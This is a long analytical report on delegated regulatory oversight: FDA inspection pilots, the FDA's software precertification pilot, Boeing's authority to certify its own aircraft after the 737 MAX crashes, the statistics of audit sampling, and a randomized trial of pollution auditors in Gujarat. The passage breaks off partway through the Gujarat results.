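The FDA is also trying one-day inspections at several kinds of facilities, which it selects with the help of AI. FDA (2026) reported that it had completed about 46 by late April and that most found nothing requiring action. FDA Law Blog noted that this might mean the selection works well, or only that low-risk facilities really are low-risk. A day may also be too short to find much. Former officials said in *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) that documenting serious problems can take a week or more. The FDA could check whether one-day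 inspections miss problems by sending a second team to fully inspect a random sample of the facilities that passed.

### Rating plants above the legal minimum

In an ordinary inspection, the FDA mainly checks whether a plant meets the legal minimum. The agency also wants to know which plants do much better, and is developing a voluntary rating called Quality Management Maturity.

The main reason for the FDA's Quality Management Maturity program is drug shortages. Quality problems and manufacturing delays caused 42 percent of new shortages from 2022 to 2024, according to *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program*, a presentation by an FDA specialist (Twum, 2026). Hospitals and pharmacies can see what a generic drug costs but not how well its maker maintains the factory. A company that spends more on reliability therefore gets little reward and may lose sales to a cheaper rival.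 In November 2022, an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously that the agency should set up a rating program.

In 2024 the FDA tested a prototype at nine plants that had volunteered. Teams of three assessors spent five days on each, in person, remotely or both. They asked standard questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5. On the use of risk in decisions, for instance, a plant gets 1 if it doesn't consider risk at all, 3 if it does so systematically in commercial manufacturing, and 5 if it has perfected this at every stage of a product's life. These were the results:

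| Practice area | Lowest plant | Highest plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to quality | 2.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Business continuity | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Advanced quality system | 2.2 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Technical excellence | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Employee engagement and empowerment | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

Each plant received a report and chose at least one thing to improve. The assessors then met its staff twice to discuss progress. The FDA concluded that the prototype could distinguish between plants, though the agency had to simplify some questions and scoring guides because assessors scored inconsistently.

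Scoring plants differently is useful only if the differences are real. One plant came last or tied for last in all five areas, and another came first or tied for first in four. Good management may improve every area, or a strong first impression may have raised every score. Plants also did best on employee engagement, where a confident presentation may help most, and worse on technical matters such as managing risk and data. The published results do not compare the scores with failed batches, recalls or shortages. Nine plants are too few for that comparison, but the FDA could keep following them and add later groups.

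The incentive is also missing so far, because the FDA has published the scores without naming the plants, and hospitals can't use them to choose a supplier. Publishing names would give companies a reason to improve, but also to coach their staff for the assessment. Buyers might also wrongly conclude that a plant with a low score makes unsafe drugs, when it may comply fully with the law.

Citeline's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reported in early 2024 that industry groups questioned the direction of the FDA's quality management maturity program and pointed to newer ways of predicting quality from data. They would have a point if a plant's record of rejected batches and late deliveries predicted shortages better than five days of interviews. To use those records, the FDA would need companies to share them and would have to check that they were accurate.

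The rating was still a prototype in 2026. A second group of plants went through it between September 2025 and April 2026, and FDA's *CDER Quality Management Maturity* invited up to nine more to apply by 13 April. For now, participants get advice, whereas the FDA's precertification pilot for software developers offered a faster route to market.

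## The FDA's attempt to precertify software developers

From 2017 to 2022, the FDA explored judging medical software partly by the company that made it. Under its proposed precertification program, Pre-Cert, the agency would assess a developer's working practices. A company that did well could sell some of its software without a product review and get a shorter review for the rest. Nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, took part in the pilot, according to Healthcare Dive.

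The pilot covered software that serves a medical purpose on its own, such as an app that treats insomnia, but not software built into a device such as a pacemaker.

### Why the FDA wanted to look at the company

In its working model, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA argued that makers of hardware devices change their products every few months or years, while software developers change theirs every few weeks or months. If each important change needs its own review, patients may wait for a correction that the company has already written. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, stressed the "unique and iterative characteristics" of digital health products, according to GovCIO Media's *Digital Health Pre-Cert Program Moves Forward at FDA*.

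Product reviews also involve some repetition. Part of a traditional application describes how the company writes and tests software in general. The FDA could check those practices once for the whole company rather than again for each product.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they only show that product reviews can be slow and repetitive. Relying on the company is safe only if companies with good practices reliably make good products, and the pilot needed to test whether they do.

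### One app's route to market

One of the FDA's own examples is a low-risk app that gives patients tailored advice on managing a chronic disease. Before launching it, the company would go through an "excellence appraisal" lasting two to five days. The appraisers would look for evidence of five principles:

- product quality, in developing, testing and maintaining software
- patient safety, as a critical factor in every decision
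- clinical responsibility, which includes evaluating the software clinically and labelling it properly
- cybersecurity responsibility
- a proactive culture, which means watching how products perform and learning from it

The company would have a lot of say in its own appraisal. It would decide which business unit to put forward, and could presumably choose its best one. It would also propose how to measure its performance. The FDA's examples include how quickly changes reach the market and whether customers like a new feature, neither of which shows that a product is safe. The agency said the appraisal was "not intended to serve as an audit".

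A company with good practices but a limited record would get Level 1 precertification, and one with a proven record would get Level 2.

Next, the company would work out which review the app needed. It would classify the app by how serious the patient's condition was and how much the software's output mattered to the decision about treatment. The FDA took this scale, which runs from type I to type IV, from an international group of regulators:

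| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives decisions about care | Software informs decisions about care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

If the disease is non-serious and the app only informs the patient's choices, the app is type I. FDA staff would confirm the classification and post basic information about the app online, and the company could start selling it without further review.

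Type IV software would still need a review at launch and after every major change. For some products in between, a Level 2 company could skip a review that a Level 1 company would need. Minor changes would need no review.

The shortened review would cover what is specific to the product, such as its algorithm, clinical data, hazards, labelling and security threats. Reviewers would skip most documents about the company's general methods, because the appraisers would already have examined them.

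Once the app was on sale, the company would monitor patients' health, users' experience and technical performance, and regularly send summaries to the FDA. In the FDA's example, an unusual number of patients stop using the app. The company discusses this with the agency, finds that most of these patients spent a long time on the same question before leaving, and redesigns that part of the app. A merger, a major reorganization or a recurring safety problem could lead to another appraisal.

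Redesigning the question is useful, but the number of patients who leave doesn't show whether the advice helps those who stay. Someone could happily follow poor advice for months. Monitoring would matter most for this app because the FDA wouldn't have reviewed its clinical evidence before launch. Yet the FDA reported in *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) that companies had plenty of measures of usability and technical performance, but that measures of health benefits were harder to find.

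### How the FDA tested the model

In its test plan, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA asked whether an appraisal and a shortened review together gave as good a basis for a decision as the traditional review.

Staff first picked old applications at random from different product areas, according to Mulero (2019) in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot*. They cut each application down to what a shortened review would include and added a mock appraisal summary. Experienced reviewers then generally said they could reach a decision with this material, according to a mid-year update (FDA, 2019).

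But the staff had based the mock summary on visits to the nine pilot companies and on public comments, so it described good practice in general, not the practices of the company whose product was under review. The result suggests that reviewers would have enough information if they already knew a company was excellent, but it doesn't show that an appraisal can distinguish an excellent company from a mediocre one.

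The next test used new applications. Companies submitted the usual documents, and FDA staff made a shortened package from them. A separate team tried to reach a decision from the package and the appraisal, and could ask to see other parts of the application if something was missing. The official decision still depended on the full application. The first product in this test was Somryst, a treatment for chronic insomnia from Pear Therapeutics.

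By 2020 the FDA had found that reviewers needed varying information from the hidden parts, and it was still looking for the reason. Reviewers may have had different habits, which training could fix. Or the products may have differed too much for any standard shortened package to suit them all.

The FDA planned to treat the model as confirmed once it stayed the same over several applications. That stability would have been weak evidence, because a model can stop changing when reviewers are comfortable with it, even if they are missing faults. A better test would have included old applications with known serious faults and counted how many of those faults the shortened review caught.

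In 2020 the agency also planned to simulate cases to test different thresholds for calling a company excellent and to see how the four parts of the model worked together. The final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes lessons from the old and new applications but gives no simulation results.

### How little the tests could cover

The FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because a law on government paperwork generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies for the same information. Other companies later volunteered for the tests, but FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* noted that it was unclear how many took part or what kind of companies they were. The final report doesn't give the number of applications in either test.

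Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who mostly represents established device companies, complained that the tests seemed "very anecdotal". According to his law firm, Epstein Becker Green, he saw no sign that the FDA would do enough reviews for a statistically significant result, or that it was using random samples or blinding. The FDA did pick the old applications at random and hide parts of the new ones, which addresses some of his complaints. But without knowing the number of applications, outsiders can't tell how much weight to give the results.

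The FDA sometimes sounded surer than its evidence allowed. In its July 2019 mid-year update, it said the appraisals had "confirmed" that companies could demonstrate the elements it was looking for. Two months later Jeff Shuren, the head of its device center, told other countries' regulators in *U.S. FDA Update* (2019) that the agency needed more appraisals before reaching firm conclusions.

The pilot never tested the most important part of the model, which was letting a company use its appraisal to put a low-risk app straight on the market. Every application went through ordinary review, so the FDA couldn't compare complaints, recalls or harm to patients between precertified companies and others. Under the test plan, a strong correlation between a company's excellence and the quality of its products would have supported the model, but the final report doesn't report one.

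### What the FDA concluded in 2022

The FDA decided that it could not practically run Pre-Cert under existing law. *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a third document with that title, describes how the agency had tried to fit the pilot into De Novo, a legal route for new types of device with low to moderate risk. When the FDA authorizes a device through De Novo, it can set conditions that also apply to later devices of the same type. Writing Pre-Cert's requirements into those conditions would have imposed them on competitors that had never joined the pilot. Few products were suitable for De Novo, so the agency also had little to test.

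The FDA also had trouble comparing the companies. They volunteered a lot of information, but the agency could not make them provide it in a standard form. It counted more than 250 overlapping measures of performance. One company might report defects per thousand lines of code and another the average time a defect stayed open.

The FDA caused part of this problem. It had started the appraisals without setting criteria, to avoid committing to a design too early, and it admitted that the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. It recommended defining the criteria beforehand and using specially trained teams. By contrast, ECSA published its criteria for South African engineering academies before its teams visited them.

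The agency also said it needed more work before it could identify even low-risk products that a company could sell after an appraisal alone, without a product review. For moderate-risk products in general, an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, suggested that the FDA may have confirmed the need for product review of moderate-risk devices.

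The pilot's most useful result is probably that appraising a company can't replace reviewing its products. An appraiser can learn from visiting a company whether it tests its code and fixes defects promptly, but not whether a particular algorithm misses cancers in older patients. The FDA still thought appraisals could shorten product reviews by letting reviewers concentrate on what an appraisal can't reveal.

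Even this saving may be smaller than it sounds. Reviewers wanted either a statement that the company was precertified, which they would not have to examine further, or a detailed report to study alongside the product, because a short summary raised more questions than it answered. Lenz pointed out that a detailed report might be as much work as the documents it replaced.

When appraising companies, the FDA learned more from data on whether their processes worked over time than from their written procedures. Remote appraisals were also valuable, though they went into less depth than visits.

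### Authority and favoritism

Critics had questioned the FDA's legal authority from early on. In October 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith sent the agency a 12-page letter with more than two dozen questions. The senators agreed that digital health needed a new approach, according to Mulero's (2018) *Senators Urge FDA to Clarify Intentions for Digital Health Pre-Cert Program*. Medtech Insight's *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion article, argues that the FDA responded by tying the pilot to De Novo, which weakened the pilot.

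A year later, the senators still doubted that the program could protect the public or that the FDA had the authority to run the pilot, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2019). They also objected that the agency would not collect the raw data behind companies' performance summaries, as Health Data Management reported in *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*. This is a serious weakness because a company that chooses its own measures and sends only summaries can obscure bad results.

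The FDA's conclusion in 2022 largely proved the critics right about its legal authority. In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), Thompson said the agency had wasted years on a program it should have known it couldn't carry out. That is a little harsh, since the FDA had said in 2019 that it might need a new law and that the pilot would help it decide. But the final report doesn't specify which powers Congress should grant, and the agency should have been able to do so after five years of work.

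Critics also thought Pre-Cert would favor established companies, which have years of data to show an appraiser. The FDA said it had designed the appraisal for companies of any size, and Level 1 was open to newcomers. Still, a Level 2 company could launch some products without the review a newcomer would need. This would be fair if a good record predicted safer software, but the pilot never showed that it did. The FDA also based its library of performance measures partly on the nine pilot companies, so later applicants might have had to resemble them.

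Thompson preferred to deal with fast-changing software by having a company instead submit a plan with its product, stating how the algorithm might change and how the company would test each change. The FDA could then allow those changes without a new review each time. Thompson said the agency had already approved several products with such plans under existing law. This approach addresses much of the supporters' argument about speed, and the FDA still examines the product before patients use it.

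### No successor by late 2026

*FDA's software pre-cert program to advance only incrementally* (McCarty, May 2022) reported that that year's main device-fee bill would give the FDA no new authority for a program like Pre-Cert. In July 2026, the agency's page on the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, still said that a new approach would require legislation, and it named no replacement.

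The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). RAPS calls the paper a "competency-based approach" in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. That phrase recalls Pre-Cert, but the paper's risk framework starts with how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Some lawyers have again questioned the agency's authority, Law360 reported in *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

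American and British officials were still developing their approaches to generative AI in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Gottlieb, who championed Pre-Cert as commissioner, has since asked Congress for separate rules for AI that academic hospitals build and use themselves, RAPS reported in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

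## Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades let aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work, whereas the FDA's pilot never let a software company skip a product review. Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect finished airplanes on the FAA's behalf, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). They did most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX. Two of these airplanes crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

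### Two certificates

Every new airplane model needs a type certificate, which approves the design. Each individual airplane then needs an airworthiness certificate, the last step before delivery, which confirms that it is safe to operate. A unit inside the manufacturer can make most of the findings behind a type certificate, but the FAA issues the certificate. The unit can issue airworthiness certificates on its own.

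The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 to replace several older kinds of delegation, and Boeing received its authorization in 2009. To qualify, a company needs enough staff, facilities and experience, and must follow an approved procedures manual, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Members of the company's ODA unit must act independently of their employer while they do the agency's work. When a Boeing engineer in the unit approves a design, she legally represents the FAA but is still on Boeing's payroll.

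The FAA intended companies to approve familiar, low-risk designs and its own engineers to approve safety-critical or novel ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. That share could be reasonable if the remaining 6 percent covered the riskiest work.

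### Who chooses and pays the unit's members

The FAA used to appoint each engineer who acted for it. ODA changed her position in several ways:

| | Individually appointed engineer, before ODA | Boeing unit member, while Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A manufacturer, or herself as a consultant | Boeing |
| Who selected her | The FAA | Boeing, with minimal FAA involvement |
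| Who paid her | Her employer or client | Boeing |
| Who supervised her delegated work | An FAA contact | Boeing managers |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers |

Long before ODA, manufacturers were paying many of the people who checked their work. The more important change under ODA was that the FAA no longer chose those people or heard from them regularly. The agency had wanted its specialists to get fewer inquiries, so Boeing's managers and advisers began filtering those inquiries. After the crashes, an international team of regulators commissioned by the FAA found that unit members could contact the agency's Boeing office directly only to understand a documented way of showing compliance. An engineer with a broader worry about a design had no easy way to raise it with the FAA.

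By 2015, FAA enforcement investigations had already found some unit members representing Boeing when they were supposed to represent the agency. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company.

### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose back down by adjusting the tail. In its review of the airplane, FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, it could repeat its command after resetting, and it had too much power to move the tail. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the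 nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The work it first kept and later delegated included safety documents about MCAS.

In 2016 Boeing redesigned the MCAS software and gave it more power over the tail. That June, Boeing engineers asked how a faulty sensor would affect it and whether pilots would struggle if it kept activating. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the engineers' colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or never dealt with them properly. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had run several tests before the redesign and had not repeated them afterward, so some of the evidence for MCAS came from an earlier, weaker version.

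The FAA certified the airplane in March 2017. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The agency began its first detailed analysis of MCAS three months later. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. In 2021, auditors at the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA, which is part of DOT, had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

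Some members of Boeing's unit had raised safety concerns about the airplane internally, but they didn't tell the FAA because no rule required it. Others may have helped to keep the agency uninformed. At a 2024 hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), Senator Tammy Duckworth discussed an internal Boeing memo that proposed not using the name MCAS when describing the airplane to a regulator. She said that a member of the unit had approved the plan, and that the FAA didn't investigate when the memo came to light.

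It is less clear that the FAA's own engineers would have stopped MCAS. The House staff thought that specialists who knew the details would probably have noticed that it could overpower the pilots' other controls. But the FAA's draft analysis in early 2019, which took those details into account, found that Boeing had complied with the rules. The agency never finished the draft because the second crash happened first. FAA reviewers had also missed a serious hazard in the 787's lithium batteries that Boeing had left out of a safety assessment. The batteries caught fire in 2013.

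The auditors, too, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the 737 MAX, but FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an old model. A back-check that only compared the unit's decisions with the rules might therefore have revealed few problems with those decisions.

After the crashes, a special committee of outside experts appointed by the Secretary of Transportation defended delegation. It warned against any move to "systematically dismantle" the system and credited the certification process with contributing to aviation's safety record, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. That record is impressive, with one passenger death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018. But it is weak evidence of how well manufacturers judge new designs, because most flights in that period used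 older ones, and the record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

### Pressure on unit members

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its certification unit. Of the more than 520 members who responded, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of those said it had happened more than once. Members cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

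The unit had about 1,500 members around that time, so only about a third of them answered the survey. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. Even if no one else had felt any, the roughly 200 who reported it would be about 14 percent of the unit. The survey doesn't show how many of them gave in to the pressure.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. That is not very reassuring, because an employee can know how to report pressure and still expect her career to suffer if she does.

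FAA staff worried about outside pressure on their agency. Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor surveyed all 7,147 people in the agency's safety organization, and 1,814 replied. Of the respondents in aircraft certification, 56 percent thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The survey may have overstated the discontent, because the response rate was low and the crashes were recent.

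Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law restricts the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react, as Senator Maria Cantwell explained in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). This restriction fits the MCAS case well because Boeing had misjudged how quickly pilots would respond. The law also gave the FAA the final say over new unit members a manufacturer selects.

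Other remedies deal with pressure on unit members. The law allows larger fines for companies that interfere with them, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had settled two cases for a total of $1.21 million, a small sum for a company its size. Both cases included allegations of undue pressure. A 2024 amendment in *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447* requires ethics training for unit members, though their ethics were probably not the main problem if their managers were applying the pressure.

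Since 2022, companies have also had to report allegations of interference to the FAA. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examines 34 of these allegations at Boeing. At first, Boeing took almost six months on average to notify the FAA. After updating its manual in June 2023, it reported allegations within seven days but still left out details that the FAA needed. The FAA took an average of 335 days to close 14 of the cases, and the other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. A unit member who complained could wait well over a year for the FAA's answer while still working at Boeing.

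### Warnings from 2015 to 2024

The DOT Office of Inspector General had criticized the FAA's oversight of ODA since 2011. Its most detailed warning before the crashes, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), came out 17 months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The FAA's staffing model assumed that every authorized company needed the same average amount of oversight, whatever its size. The model also left out the office that oversaw Boeing, so the FAA couldn't tell whether that office, the largest of its kind, with about 40 staff, had enough people.

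The staff the FAA did have spent a lot of time on trivial faults. The auditors read 123 findings from the FAA's audits of five companies and judged about half of them minor, such as a company's use of its marketing name on a technical document. In another case, the FAA and a company took over a year to resolve an issue with informal notes left in a project file.

One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing the FAA's work at a manufacturer and reviewed nine of them in a year. A sample that small could easily miss occasional poor work, and the auditors' statistician recommended reviewing almost 60. The FAA also reviewed only 16 of the 411 people who acted for it at suppliers.

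In February 2017, a month before the 737 MAX was certified, three unions representing FAA staff warned the agency against its plan to do less checking during certification and more auditing afterwards. They argued that the audits would probably miss unsafe designs, and that many airplanes would already be carrying passengers by then. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' work, but MCAS soon became a strong example of the danger they described.

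The 2020 law also required an expert panel to review Boeing. The panel began work in March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Forty-four of the recommendations were for Boeing, seven were for the FAA and two were for both, and the FAA agreed with them all, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

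The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by separating the unit from its design engineers. But managers could still punish unit members through their salary or furlough ranking. The panel was also concerned that experienced engineers were leaving the unit, so those who remained had less time to train newcomers.

Many Boeing employees could not explain the company's safety program or their own part in it. Boeing tracked how many people completed its safety training but not whether they had learned anything. A nuclear plant could not treat an operator as trained just for completing a course. Product safety determined only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022. The panel reviewed no other manufacturer, so its findings don't show whether Boeing was unusually bad.

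In January 2024, while the review panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff. A factory photograph showed that workers had closed the plug without at least three of the bolts meant to hold it in place.

That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had done more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its own rules required only 54. But inspectors chose what to audit partly from their own experience and rarely visited outside the Monday-to-Friday day shift. The FAA's system did not record which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes they had checked unless they found a fault. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts produced the most rework at its 787 plant, but the inspectors never asked for it.

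The FAA also accepted poor explanations of faults. Boeing said the root cause of repeated faults at one supplier was "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". The FAA accepted this explanation at least three times, along with changes to inspections that did not address that mindset.

### How the FAA took certificates back and returned them

The FAA has withdrawn only part of Boeing's authority, and has returned that part in stages.

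| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| February 2022 | The FAA takes over certificates for the 787 because of production faults |
| May 2022 | The FAA renews Boeing's overall authorization for three years instead of the usual five |
| August 2023 | FAA officials ask their superiors to return the certificates to Boeing |
| January 2024 | The door plug blows out before the superiors have decided |
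| June 2025 | Another three-year renewal takes effect |
| September 29, 2025 | Boeing and the FAA start issuing certificates for some airplanes in alternating weeks |
| July 20, 2026 | Boeing resumes issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes |

The main failure behind the crashes was in the approval of the design, and the FAA's takeover of these certificates did not address it. Boeing's unit kept its role in approving designs, within the limits of the 2020 law. The takeover did relieve some pressure on unit members. FAA managers thought members faced the most pressure at the final inspection, because Boeing could submit an airplane at any time and was waiting to deliver it. The FAA made Boeing schedule inspections instead.

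The request in August 2023 was poorly supported. An FAA official said the quality of Boeing's airplanes had steadily improved, but the auditors analysed that official's data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors may have become stricter over that time, but the data didn't show an improvement. The agency had done only three inspections for the 787. The managers behind the request also didn't know that colleagues were investigating claims of undue pressure.

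The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for letting Boeing issue the certificates again, but could not produce them. It agreed to set specific and measurable criteria by September 30, 2025, and began sharing the task of issuing certificates with Boeing the day before that deadline. FAA (2025) cited a thorough review of Boeing's production quality but did not give a threshold that the company had met. The 2026 announcement that returned the task fully to Boeing did not give one either.

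In April 2025, before the renewal, Cantwell had asked how Boeing had met the conditions of its previous one. The FAA had said in 2022 that it would expect confirmation of several improvements, including the unit's independence and its protection from interference. In her letter, Cantwell called the August 2023 request troubling, partly because the fuselage of the Alaska Airlines jet was on its way to Boeing's factory that month.

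FAA (2026) based the full return of Boeing's authority mainly on eight months in which Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. Findings about production quality were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. If Boeing's unit had been lenient, it would probably have recorded fewer faults in its own weeks. The trial was sensible because FAA managers had said they couldn't judge Boeing's measures to protect its staff from pressure until those staff were doing final inspections again, and alternating allowed that while the FAA kept part of the job.

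But Boeing knew whether it or the FAA was certifying airplanes in a given week and could have held back a troublesome one, and unit members knew that the FAA would compare their results with its own. The FAA's announcement also includes no figures. It would be more convincing if FAA inspectors reexamined a random sample of the airplanes that Boeing had just passed, and they could keep doing this now that the trial is over.

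The FAA's other reason was that its inspectors could now spend more time watching earlier stages of production. The door plug failure supports this argument. The Alaska Airlines jet left the factory in October 2023, when only the FAA could issue its airworthiness certificate, so the agency's final check had not caught the missing bolts. An inspector would have had a better chance of noticing that they were missing while workers were closing the plug.

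### Too few people to take over

The FAA could take back the final certificates because the job was fairly small. It did more than 900 inspections for these certificates in under three years, or about one a day. Taking back the design work would be much harder because the agency's Boeing office had about 45 employees overseeing about 1,500 unit members. Of those employees, 24 were engineers, and only six of the engineers were senior.

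In 2015 the FAA had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors for the country's 1,600 manufacturers, fewer people than Boeing's unit alone. Some unit members also had other duties at Boeing, so the FAA could replace the unit with fewer people, but it would still need hundreds who understood Boeing's designs. That year the agency told the auditors that without ODA, aircraft production and repair would be "unacceptably delayed".

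Delegation can also erode the expertise the regulator would need to stop delegating. The international team suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the 737 MAX because they had been so little involved. An engineer who has spent years auditing a company's procedures may not be ready to analyse its flight-control software.

Boeing therefore has little reason to fear losing its whole authorization, but the FAA could credibly threaten to take back functions one at a time. That threat would be credible for design work only if the FAA kept enough specialists practising in each safety-critical area, which would cost more and duplicate some of Boeing's work.

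Even if the FAA did the certification work itself, it might not be independent of Boeing. Before letting the 737 MAX fly again, the FAA ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests, according to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee.

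## What experiments and studies show about audits

The FAA's frequent audits of Boeing did not stop workers from leaving the bolts out of a door plug. To judge whether audits work, we need to know both whether they find faults and whether they reduce harm, because an audit can do one without the other. An auditor may find a fault that the firm never fixes. A firm that expects an audit may fix its faults beforehand, so the audit does some good even though the auditor finds nothing.

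Few studies measure both. The most useful ones assigned auditors or inspections at random, so the firms they compared were alike to begin with.

### How many files to re-examine

The rarer unsound approvals are, the more files a back-check needs. If a share *p* of approvals is unsound, the chance that *n* random files contain none is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) files, or roughly 3 divided by *p*.

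| Share of approvals that are unsound | Chance that 20 files contain none | Files needed to cut that chance to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 percent | 14 |
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 36 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 82 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 98 percent | 2,995 |

Sampling is therefore useful for catching careless firms but unreliable for catching a rare, disastrous mistake. Auditors can sample somewhat fewer files at small firms. If an employer has approved only 100 engineers, five of them unsoundly, 45 files are enough, though that is nearly half of its approvals.

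These figures assume that the person re-examining the files recognizes every unsound approval she sees. If she recognizes only half of them, she has a 60 percent chance of finding nothing in 20 files, and she needs 119 files to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

The formula no longer works if the firm picks the files. Suppose a firm has made 1,000 approvals, 50 of them unsound, and withholds 40 that it knows are unsound. An auditor who then draws 59 of the remaining files has about a 53 percent chance of seeing no unsound approval, compared with less than 5 percent if the firm had withheld none. If the firm knows about all 50, it can withhold them all so that the auditor finds none.

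An auditor can also choose the files that look riskiest. She will probably find more faults that way, but she can't use the result to estimate how common faults are in the rest. It makes sense to draw some files at random and choose others for their risk.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons each year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

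As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors were often not taking all the readings.

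Researchers worked with the regulator to test a new audit system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system, and the other 240 stayed on the old one.

At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

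Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants on the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. One of the pollutants was particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in smoke.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73 percent | 39 percent |
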